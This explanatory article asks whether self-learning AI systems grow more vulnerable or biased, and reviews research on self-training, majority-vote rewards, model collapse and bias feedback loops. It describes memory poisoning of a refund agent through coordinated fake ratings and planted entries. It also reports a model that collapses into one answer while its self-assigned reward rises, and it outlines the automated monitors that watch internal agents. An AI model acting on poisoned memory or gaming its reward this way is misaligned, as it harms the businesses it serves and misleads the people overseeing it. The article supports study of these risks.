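# Do AI systems that learn without human supervision become easier to attack and more biased?

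## What it means for an AI system to learn without human supervision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of their abilities from examples. For decades, people gathered and sorted those examples and marked the right answers. Many systems now learn partly from material they produce. Some play games against themselves. Others grade their own answers, train on text they wrote earlier, or keep notes on past tasks to consult in later ones. A *self-learning system* is one whose behaviour changes because of data, labels, feedback or records it produced.

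Learning without human supervision costs little and often works very well, sometimes better than learning from people. But it also gives people fewer chances to spot mistakes, and the system can then learn from those mistakes. This raises the worry that such systems become easier to attack, or more biased, than they would under human supervision. Whether the worry is right depends a good deal on what "without human supervision" means, because in practice people are always involved to some extent.

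### Training, labels and reward

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights. A program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast collection of documents. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presents everything after pretraining as ways of drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created.

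One of those ways is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as ten thousand polite and accurate replies to customers. Chatbots learn to decline dangerous requests mostly during this stage.

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "spam" on an email, "correct" on a solution, or a note that one reply is better than another. A reward is a number that scores what the system did without showing what it should have done instead. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely. Rewards can come from a person, from the model's own evaluation of its work, or from an *external verifier*, a check that does not depend on that evaluation, such as the result of a chess game or a test that runs code the model wrote to see whether it works.

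Pretraining needs no handmade labels because the model learns to predict the next word of a document, and the document already contains that word. Engineers call this "self-supervised" learning. The name causes some confusion, because people wrote most of the documents and a model trained only on human text has not yet learned from itself.

### Four loops

In self-play, a system learns by playing against, or setting tasks for, copies of itself. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way, without human games. It used a search through possible moves to pick each one, then trained its network to predict, from each position, the moves the search had favoured and the eventual winner. The improved network then guided the next games. KataGo, a free Go program, learned in much the same way. Language models can do something similar. In Absolute Zero,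 one of the systems that *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested for safety, a single model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them. People still have a role in all these systems. For AlphaZero, they supplied the rules, an exact definition of winning, the network design and the search, but they did not supervise its moves.

Self-labelling trains a model without an answer key. Suppose a model writes 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, of which 40 end in "12" and the rest in various other numbers. The training program treats 12 as correct and rewards those 40 solutions, which makes the model more likely to answer 12 next time. This is called a *majority-vote reward*. People chose the problems, built the starting model and decided to use agreement in place of correct answers, but they didn't supply the answers themselves. The program would therefore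 reward 12 even if the right answer were 15.

In the third loop, a model retrains on its own output. Self-Instruct, a method published by Yizhong Wang and colleagues in 2022, started from 175 tasks written by people. GPT-3, an early language model, used these as patterns to generate about 52,000 more instructions with answers. The researchers applied rules to remove near-duplicates and malformed items, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rest. People therefore supplied the initial tasks, the filtering rules and all the text used to pretrain GPT-3. The same loop happens less deliberately when a company trains its next model on web pages and some of them were written by its last one.

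The fourth loop doesn't change the model's weights. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running code, searching the web or sending messages. SE-Agent, a coding agent that Shao and colleagues examined, extracts strategies from its past attempts at software problems and receives them as text when it works on new ones. AgentNet stores whole records of successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones. Agents of the Alita type write small programs during a job and keep them as tools for later jobs. People provide the underlying model, the instructions for what to save and, usually, the tasks, but they may never read what the agent saves.

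Shao and colleagues give this kind of learning a compact formula. They write the agent's state as $\theta = (M, mem, T, W)$: the language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order in which steps or cooperating agents run. On task number $i$ the agent produces a trajectory $\tau_i$, the sequence of situations it met and actions it took, and receives feedback $r_i$ from the environment or from its own critique. An update rule $f$ then yields the next state:

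$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

The designer looks for an $f$ that maximizes total utility over many tasks, where utility is typically some measure of performance. The formula accounts for safety only if someone has included it in that measure.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) breaks $f$ into three steps. First, the agent turns its experience and feedback into a set of candidate updates. Next, a selection step picks one of them, or none, based on an estimate of usefulness and a separate condition for safety and authorisation. Last, the system commits the chosen update, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it. The separate condition matters because an update can be useful without being permitted. A trick that worked once comes with "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". Breaking $f$ into steps also shows that a person could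 intervene between the proposal and the commitment.

Chen and colleagues use the term *self-evolving agent* only for an agent that makes such updates inside its own running loop, so that they can change what it does later. For example, an assistant that consults a manual qualifies if it edits the manual, but not if it only looks things up.

"Unsupervised" is therefore a poor yes-or-no category. According to the National Law Review, most frameworks for governing AI assume a human who can "observe, evaluate and intervene", but a training loop can lose any of these functions while keeping the others. What replaces human judgment can also be more reliable than the human was. The result of a chess game is a better measure of play than a tired annotator's rating, whereas a majority vote among a model's own guesses is only as good as the guesses.

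### Attack, poisoning, drift and bias

Four kinds of problem recur in discussions of self-learning systems, and they are easy to confuse. As an example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. After each chat, the customer rates it from one to five stars, and the agent saves the conversation with its rating in memory. When a new customer writes, the agent looks up similar conversations that were rated highly and imitates them. In the formula, the chat is the trajectory, the rating is the feedback, and the new state is the old memory plus one entry.

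Customers give the star ratings based on whether they were pleased, but no employee who knows the refund policy reads a conversation before the agent reuses it. The agent is learning from its own past conversations, sorted by a rough human signal.

An *adversarial attack* is an input, or a way of playing a game, that an opponent chooses to make an AI system fail. For example, a customer might claim to be the regional manager and cite a made-up rule to get an AI customer service agent to refund a coat bought four years ago. If the agent had no memory, the harm would end with that chat.

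*Poisoning* is an attack that changes what the system learns, so the harm continues after the attack ends. Suppose fraudsters open two hundred accounts, ask for refunds without receipts, and give the agent five stars whenever it agrees. Soon the best-rated examples in its memory all show an agent that never asks for receipts, and other customers get refunds without receipts too. Attackers can also plant a fabricated entry directly in the memory. The survey by Chen and colleagues covers this technique.

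*Drift* is a gradual, unintended change in behaviour over rounds of learning, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, honest customers like refunds and rate them well, so an agent offers refunds more and more readily, eventually to people who only wanted to know where their parcel was. Shao and colleagues use a similar refund agent as an illustration. Chen and colleagues suggest that drift could arise when selection keeps whatever succeeded locally and leaves out constraints or counterexamples that nobody wrote into the score.

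*Emergent bias* is a systematic skew towards or against a group, a view or a kind of answer that was absent or weaker before the system learned from itself. For example, customers who write fluent English might give higher ratings. The agent's best-rated conversations would then mostly be with them, so it would have better examples to follow when replying to them, and customers with weaker English would get shorter replies and fewer refunds. If the agent already treated customers this way on its first day, it is still biased, but the bias came from somewhere else, most likely pretraining.

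These four problems overlap in practice. Drift can produce bias, and so can deliberate poisoning. An agent that has become more generous through drift will also believe less convincing lies than it did before. The shop may not be able to tell from its accounts which problem it has, because a rising refund rate looks much the same whether fraudsters or contented customers caused it.

### Easier to attack than what?

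To call a system "more susceptible" is to make a comparison, and a surprising amount of disagreement comes from leaving the second half out. Suppose the shop writes 100 requests that its policy forbids and keeps them as a *held-out test*, one that stays outside the learning loop and has trusted answers. On the first day the agent declines 95 of them. That share is its refusal rate. Three months later it declines 70. (The figures are invented.)

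This compares the system with itself before it learned. Shao and colleagues made the same sort of comparison when they measured models' safety before and after self-training. It may be the only comparison that matters to the shop's owner, since it shows that the agent she has now is worse than the one she bought. But it doesn't show that missing supervision made the agent worse. Further training of any sort may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whoever supplied the examples. A memory full of past chats makes the prompt longer, and the agent might overlook its instructions in a long prompt even if a careful manager had written every line. An agent that has become more competent may also complete harmful tasks that it used to bungle, which raises the *attack success rate* (the share of harmful requests or attacks that achieve their aim) even if the agent is no more willing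 to attempt them.

A second baseline is the same system taught with human labels. The experimenter uses the same starting model, customers and amount of learning, but has employees mark the conversations as good or bad. If this agent also ends up declining 70 requests, the lack of human supervision did no visible harm, and learning itself is the likely cause. If it declines 93, the source of the labels matters. The comparison is hard to run fairly because human labels cost money, so experimenters tend to have fewer of them. Employees also have prejudices of their own, so the agent could end up with better refusals but worse bias.

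The remaining baseline adds a human check to the existing loop. Star ratings still determine what counts as success, but an employee reads each conversation before it enters the memory and can reject it. This isolates supervision more narrowly than new labels do, because the learning signal stays the same and only the check is added. The employee needs enough time to evaluate each conversation, which someone approving four hundred an hour would not have. A careful experimenter would also test a program that compares each refund with the written policy. If the program did as well as the employee, then the loop needed a check, but not necessarily by a person.

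Human supervision would plausibly help with safety. Shao and colleagues point out that in ordinary fine-tuning somebody curates the data and can add safety examples, while a self-evolving agent's autonomy limits that kind of control. Comparing an agent with an earlier version of itself cannot test this explanation, though, because both versions lack a curator.

### How much of AI development AI now does

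In a wider loop, AI systems do the work of building their successors. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published figures on this in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

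"Led" refers to level 4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where a system finds a problem, works out what to do, and builds, tests and deploys a solution with no human in the loop. At level 3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and Anthropic found none at level 5. Epoch AI has also listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current systems automate each one.

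Anthropic compiled these numbers itself from internal records, including Slack messages. The closest thing to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated for 11 weeks and found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of models as assistants. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

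About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and their supervision was mostly automated. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. Mint reports that about 50 of those went to a human each week.

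## Why a model that learns from its own answers can drift

One cause of drift is chance, because a model that trains on a sample of its own output learns only what happened to be in the sample. The other is selection, which happens when the training program rewards some outputs and not others. Chance is easier to understand alone, so the first example is a model that copies its output without judging it.

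### Copying without choosing

Imagine a model that writes descriptions of birds, 1% of which are about puffins. It writes 100 descriptions, a second model learns to reproduce the proportions in those 100, the second model writes 100 more for a third, and so on. Nothing in this process favours or disfavours puffins, so their share stays at 1% on average. But the chance that the first 100 descriptions include no puffins is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model has an example of a puffin to learn from. When the first 100 do include puffins, their average share is about 1.6%, which keeps the overall average at 1%.

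The loss of puffins is part of a general loss of variety. If one kind of output has share $p$, the probability that exactly one of two randomly picked outputs is of that kind is $2p(1-p)$. Drawing $n$ samples per round multiplies the expected value of this probability by $1 - 1/n$. With 100 samples per round, the expected value halves after about 69 rounds, and eventually every description is about the same bird. Larger samples slow this down, but they mostly move the problem to rarer cases. An output that occurs once in 10,000 times has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000, about the same chance as a one-in-100 output has of being missing from a sample of 100.

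This drift is central to what researchers call model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They studied successive models, each trained on the output of earlier ones, and found that rare material disappeared first. Each model also makes errors in estimating how common different material is, and the next model inherits those errors.

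Keeping the original data helps prevent losses from becoming permanent. Suppose the training set keeps the first 100 descriptions, one of them about a puffin, and adds 100 from the next model. If the new batch has no puffins, their share falls to 0.5%, but a later model can still learn about them and write about them again. There is some disagreement over how much this helps. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even small amounts of generated text. Chance alone wouldn't cause that, because a small share of generated text can remove very little from a large original set. Any such sensitivity would have to come from errors in the generated text.

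In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) list data mixing among the remedies others have proposed, citing work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues on accumulating real and generated data. But they say it is an open question how much of this carries over to reinforcement learning, where the model doesn't imitate its output directly and a reward determines what is reinforced.

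### Copying the majority

A majority-vote reward favours whatever answer is already ahead. Take a single problem with two possible answers, and a model that gives the correct one 70% of the time. Each round, the model writes three answers, and the next model gives the correct answer as often as a majority of three would have been correct. If $p$ is the current share of correct answers, the next share is

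$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term is the chance that all three answers are correct, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Over four rounds, the share of correct answers rises from 70% to 78%, 88%, 96% and then 99.5%, even though nobody told the model the answer.

The same rule ruins a model that starts on the wrong side. If it gives the correct answer 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60% of the time, the correct share falls to 35%, then 28%, then 20%. Plain copying would have left both models where they were, on average. (The bad case depends on the wrong answers agreeing. If the other 60% is spread thinly over many different mistakes, the correct answer is the most common one at 40%, and a vote over enough samples will lift it.)

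Subtracting $p$ from $p'$ gives the change in one round, which simplifies to

$$p' - p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Actual reinforcement learning adjusts the weights slightly after each vote instead of copying the majority outright. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated the average adjustment and arrived at the same expression. The derivation labels the two answers plus and minus, with $p$ the probability of plus, and uses the logit $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 95% is about 3. In the simplest training method, a rewarded plus raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded minus lowers it in proportion to $p$.

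With three samples, a plus earns a reward if at least one of the other two is also a plus, which has probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A minus earns one with probability $1-p^2$. Weighting each push by how often it occurs gives the average drift:

$$F = p(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] - (1-p)p\left[1-p^2\right] = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Here $F$ is the movement in $z$, whereas the copying example gave the movement in $p$, but it is interpreted the same way. The factor $2p-1$ makes the drift upward if plus is ahead and downward if minus is. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain, so it settles there and stops learning. At exactly 50% the drift is zero, but any lead that arises by luck will then grow. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. Larger groups of samples change the shape of the curve, but Ding shows that the drift is always towards the current majority.

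He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved a matching result for language models with any number of answers. If the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, its probability converges to 1. They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 rounds. The reward was the model's confidence, which works much like a vote. On 22 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

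Luck matters most when two answers start out close. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on multiple-choice questions and found that a few early votes settle which answer wins. In one simulated example with two close leaders, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. In the groups of questions where training continued, an answer that had reached 95% probability stayed ahead in all 1,792 cases. Early luck can also help, because the runner-up is sometimes correct, as it was for 113 of one model's 500 questions.

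So far, self-labelling seems to make a model commit more firmly to the answers it already favours. This should help on problems where the model is usually right and hurt on the rest, and the effect on one problem should not depend on the others.

### How a model ends up giving one answer to everything

Real training runs start better than this but end worse. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on several sets of problems. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the majority answer served as the label. For comparison, they trained the same model with the true answers. Early on, the two versions performed similarly, and the self-labelled model became about twice as accurate as the original on new problems.

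On the hardest set, about 17,400 competition problems known as DAPO, the self-labelled model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the level that the model trained on true labels eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed, and at the same moment the reward it earned from its own votes jumped. The model trained on true labels kept improving. By step 1,200, the self-labelled model gave the answer 1 to every problem, along with fragments of unrelated text.

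Here *collapse* covers more than the disappearance of puffins. It means that outputs lose variety or accuracy while the system's own score may stay high. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the highest reward by always giving the same answer, without solving the problems. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model rewarded by majority vote could succeed by answering 0 to every problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw a real model fail in much the same way. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority votes, it improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that kept its votes in agreement.

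The formula for a single problem predicts that a model will become certain of 12 on one problem and 350 on another, and that some of those answers will be wrong. It doesn't predict that they will all be 0.

He and colleagues found that training was more stable on small sets of problems than on large ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the amount of training was the same. The runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable. Those with 512 or more collapsed, meaning that the reward rose while accuracy fell. When the researchers repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem set never collapsed and the 512-problem set always did.

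Surprisingly, more data makes things worse. The explanation that He and colleagues favour is that a model trained on 32 problems can memorise an answer for each without changing much else. By one measure, the model moved about twice as far from its starting point when trained on 512 problems as when trained on 32. Training didn't collapse even on a set of 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers to those problems, but its scores on other mathematics tests still improved.

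Ding offers a more exact account, in which the problems pull one another along. A network stores what it has learned about different problems in the same weights. Some changes to those weights affect one problem, while others affect all of them in the same way, such as a habit of giving short answers or a liking for a particular number. Ding writes the logit of problem $i$ as

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

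where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, $v$ is the shared part, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared part affects each problem. With $N$ problems and a learning rate $\eta$, the average motion is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all problems. The first term is the usual drift towards each problem's own majority, and it gets slower as $N$ grows, since training has to divide its attention. The second term collects a push from every problem, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$.

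If the model leans towards plus on half the problems and towards minus on the other half, the pushes on the shared part cancel. For example, if it answers plus 60% of the time on one problem and 40% on another, the drifts are +0.048 and −0.048. If a run of lucky samples then nudges the shared part so that the probabilities become 65% and 45%, the drifts become about +0.068 and −0.025, and their sum pushes the shared part further in the same direction. When the model is more confident, the drifts push the shared part back after a nudge. At 90% and 10% they cancel, but at 92% and 12% they are about +0.062 and −0.080. According to Ding's calculation, problems amplify a shared nudge when the probability of plus is between about 21% and 79%, and resist it outside that range.

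Whether the model collapses therefore depends on a race. Each problem is slowly becoming certain of its own answer, which takes it out of the dangerous range. Meanwhile, the shared nudge is growing. With more problems, each one takes longer to become certain, so the nudge has longer to grow. The critical number of problems is approximately

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left[F^\star/F(a)\right]}$$

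where $\delta$ is the size of the initial lucky nudge, $a$ is the size of the logit at the start, and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is the drift at the edge of the dangerous range. Ding simulated this model with real sampling and voting, and a value of about 2.6 for the numerator fitted the results. For example, if $\lambda = 0.1$ and the model starts out giving its preferred answers 62% of the time, so that $a = 0.5$, the formula gives a little over 500 problems, and the simulations put the threshold at about 536. Above the threshold, every problem ended up with the same answer even though 80% of the initial majorities had been correct. If all the problems started outside the dangerous range, the simulated model never collapsed, however many there were.

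Fitting a formula to its own simulation is a weak test, so Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary version collapsed more often as the number of training problems grew and when Ding made its initial answers less certain.

A second version of the network ran twice, once on the original digits and once with the two halves swapped, and its answer was the difference between the two outputs. The subtraction cancelled any change that moved all outputs equally, which removed the shared direction. This version never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared direction by adding an adjustable constant to the answer, collapse returned, and it happened more often when the constant had a stronger effect. This is good evidence that the shared direction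 was a cause of collapse, at least in that network.

The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Predictions from measurements of the network before training fell on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, which is no better than always guessing "collapse". They did rank risky runs above safe ones fairly well, but they underestimated how often runs would collapse. In one setting where hardly any problems started in the dangerous range, 17 of 42 runs collapsed anyway. This is partly because training changes how strongly problems affect one another, while the formula assumes that this stays fixed.

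Ding tried to stop the network from giving everyone the same answer by adding a bonus for keeping the overall mix of plus and minus balanced. This worked, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled into another pattern that was balanced but unrelated to the task. Checking only whether the answers were varied would not have revealed the problem.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also attributes the drift to combining voting with shared weights, and argues that this inevitably makes the model give the same answer to every input. "Inevitably" seems too strong, given the stable runs on small sets. The paper proposes preventing the final answer from directly affecting the weights, so that the reward acts only on the reasoning before it.

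No one has measured $\lambda$ in a large language model as this theory would require, but several findings fit it. Shafayat and colleagues avoided collapse by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. That was still about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 with which He and colleagues had trouble, and the model went through them three times. One way they picked easy problems was to choose those on which the model's answers already agreed most often. The model is confident about these problems, so a shared nudge should affect them less. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the initially leading answer won 83% of the time when each question was trained alone but only 68% when 64 questions shared the same weights.

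So no number of problems is safe in every case. Shafayat and colleagues found two other ways to avoid the worst drift. One was to hold out 1% of the problems with true answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaked. The other was to take the majority labels from the original model once and keep them fixed, so that a model that started answering 1 to everything would no longer be rewarded for it. The fixed labels gave similar accuracy and much more stable training.

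### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

It is still unclear why training on wrong labels works so well in the early stages. In tests by He and colleagues, a model improved elsewhere even when almost all of its labels were wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that it is a mistake to analyze this one problem at a time, as is usually done, because training adds up the suggested changes from hundreds of problems and applies the total to weights that all the problems share. They found that at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label has very little influence even on its own problem.

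To measure the total effect of wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues recorded how each response would change the weights, then calculated the total update twice, once with majority-vote labels and once with true ones. Both calculations used the same responses, so only the labels differed. The researchers compared the directions of the two updates by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

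Even two updates from true labels don't point in exactly the same direction if they come from different problems. Across five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, the cosine between two such updates ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. When Wilson and colleagues replaced one of the two with a majority-vote update, the cosine barely changed. The largest drop was from 0.438 to 0.399, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After they corrected for the noise from using a limited number of problems, the cosine between the two kinds of update was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models. That is 1 within the margin of error, so the majority vote pushed the models in the same direction as true labels would have.

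In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The majority-vote update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them, because of what the model learned from the other problems.

Wilson and colleagues took responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with their true right-or-wrong labels and flipped some of the labels. They chose which to flip either at random or by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table gives the corrected cosine similarity between the update from the flipped labels and the true update.

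| Share of marks flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.) With 30% of the marks flipped at random, the update still pointed in the right direction. Flipping marks by the shared rule turned it slightly away from the truth. Both methods produced about the same number of errors in each row, so the difference came from whether the errors had something in common.

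*Error coherence* is the degree to which mistakes on different examples push learning in the same direction. Random flips largely cancel because some make the model favour long answers and others short ones. Similarly, a person who takes 100 steps in random directions ends up roughly 10 steps from where they started, rather than the 100 they would cover in a straight line. If each mark has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, the average update keeps the direction of the correct update but shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its size, or 40% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. Errors from the shared rule add up because it always favours shorter answers.

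Wilson and colleagues express this in a formula for misdirection, $R_\perp$, the size of the sideways part of the update relative to the true update:

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of problems in a batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of them with a wrong label. The typical sizes of the error and the true signal on one problem are $s_e$ and $s_g$. Coherence, $\rho$, is the average agreement in direction between problems, with $\rho_e$ for the errors and $\rho_g$ for the true signal.

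Suppose that 30% of labels are wrong, errors and signal are equally large, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to one of the measured values. If the errors have no coherence, the formula gives a misdirection of about 0.22 in a batch of 256 problems and 0.04 in a batch of 10,000. If they are as coherent as the signal, it is about 0.35 in the smaller batch and still 0.30 in the larger one. More data therefore averages out incoherent errors but not coherent ones. The errors that majority voting actually made were close to incoherent. On Qwen3-4B-Base, they were about 30 to 60 times less coherent than the true signal, roughly the level that a random reward would give.

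Other rewards that need no answer key did slightly worse, because they favour a certain kind of response on every problem. Rewarding the answer with the most confidence behind it gave a cosine of 0.975, and using a separately trained model to score responses gave 0.982. These shortfalls are small, but a small push in the same wrong direction at every step could matter over a long run. Rewarding length alone did much worse, with a cosine of −0.415.

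Complete training runs by Rahman and colleagues support the same conclusion. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer to that problem, so each error was specific to its problem. In most settings, corrupting up to 30% of the labels did little harm. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse at 50% and above. When they used majority votes for all the labels, only the models with special mathematical training improved. The harm from wrong labels therefore depends a good deal on what the model already knows.

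Wilson and colleagues' result is about single updates, so it does not show that training on majority votes works as well as training on true labels. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of label, the accuracy of a single answer on a standard set of 500 problems rose by about 24 percentage points with majority-vote labels and 26 with true labels. But the accuracy of a majority of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote labels, compared with 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch size did not close this gap in a shorter comparison, so something other than leftover noise in each update must have caused it.

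The errors may also become more coherent over time. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true signal. That is small but above chance, and the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would. The training runs used only one model, from a family that sometimes improves even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

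Twenty steps is also far fewer than the hundreds that the collapses described above took. Wilson and colleagues' result explains the early rise well and doesn't contradict the later fall. At the start, a model's mistakes on different problems are mostly unrelated, so they cancel. If a shared preference for some answer grows, as in Ding's model, the mistakes become more alike. By the time the model answers 1 to everything, its mistakes all follow the same rule. No study has yet tracked error coherence throughout a collapse, so this way of connecting the two results is still a conjecture.

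The two lines of work also suggest different remedies. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels from the original model made training more stable, but Wilson and colleagues found that such labels delivered much less of the true update than fresh votes, even though the fixed labels were nearly as accurate. Fresh votes keep the errors incoherent at first, but they can get worse as the model collapses. Where an external verifier exists, it would avoid this trade-off.

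Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to do worst where a model's errors are similar from the start, such as on widely held misconceptions, though they did not test this. Voting works better in mathematics because there are many unrelated ways to get a sum wrong. It would work much less well where a model has a prejudice about a group of people, since that prejudice could push the answers to thousands of questions in the same direction.

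## Whether bias grows over repeated rounds of self-training

Since 2022, several research groups have tested whether a model that trains on its own output becomes more prejudiced with every round, and their results conflict. The prejudice should grow if it pushes thousands of the model's answers in the same direction. The results conflict partly because the groups use the word "bias" for three different things.

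One kind of bias is unequal treatment of groups. For example, a model might identify nurses from their biographies more reliably when the nurses are women. Researchers measure this by giving the model examples with known answers and comparing its error rates for men and women.

Another kind of bias is a slant in the opinions or tone of the model's writing, such as a lean towards one political party or a habit of flattery. This usually has no answer key, so researchers score the text with a classifier or a second language model and check whether the score changes from round to round.

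"Bias" also refers to conventions that form among several agents. Groups may settle on one option far more often than chance would predict, even though no member favours it when tested alone. To detect this, researchers start many identical groups and count how many settle on each option.

### When a loop keeps a bias within limits

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out a condition under which a bias stays bounded. In their example, a program tags photographs of women who work in hospitals. Suppose two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. If the program always picks the most likely tag, it will tag every woman as a nurse. If people post the photographs with these tags and the next program trains on them, its training data will contain an even larger majority of women tagged as nurses.

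The program could instead tag a random two thirds of the women as nurses. This would keep the proportions in the data the same, but the tags would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% if the program always answered "nurse". Keeping the proportions stable can therefore conflict with the usual aim of making as few mistakes as possible.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the bias of a model's outputs stays, on average, within a small amount $\delta$ of the bias in its training data. In their loop, people label $m$ new examples in each round and the current model labels another $k$. They proved that the model's bias then never differs from the human level by more than

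$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The formula is easiest to understand once the loop has settled and the training data have stopped changing. Suppose the data are then more biased than human data by an amount $b$. The model adds at most $\delta$, so in the worst case its labels have an excess bias of $b+\delta$. Each new batch mixes these with human labels, which have no excess bias, so the batch's excess bias is $\frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta)$. This must equal $b$ because the data are no longer changing, so $b = \frac{k}{m}\delta$, and the model's own excess bias is $b+\delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\delta$.

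The limit is $2\delta$ if people label half of the new examples and $5\delta$ if they label a fifth. If people label none, $m$ is zero and there is no limit. So the guarantee depends on fresh human data in every round, which a system that learns only from itself doesn't have. Even without that data, a perfect sampler, with $\delta = 0$, would keep its bias steady on average, although the bias would drift randomly.

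In practice, choosing the most likely answer sometimes does little harm. Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model-made labels, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Classifiers that fit their training data very closely tend to behave like samplers on hard cases, without being designed to.

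The results for gender were worse. In the photographs of activities such as cooking, about 70% of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90% of the people as women before any feedback. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. In activities where men were the majority, the labels shifted towards men. The feedback loop clearly made the bias worse, but even when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, 20 of the 27 points of bias came from ordinary training on human labels.

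For text, Taori and Hashimoto used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and compared random sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation. They counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of outputs with toxic language stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. Since 23% of the human text was toxic, the model's output was less toxic than its data from the start, and beam search widened that gap.

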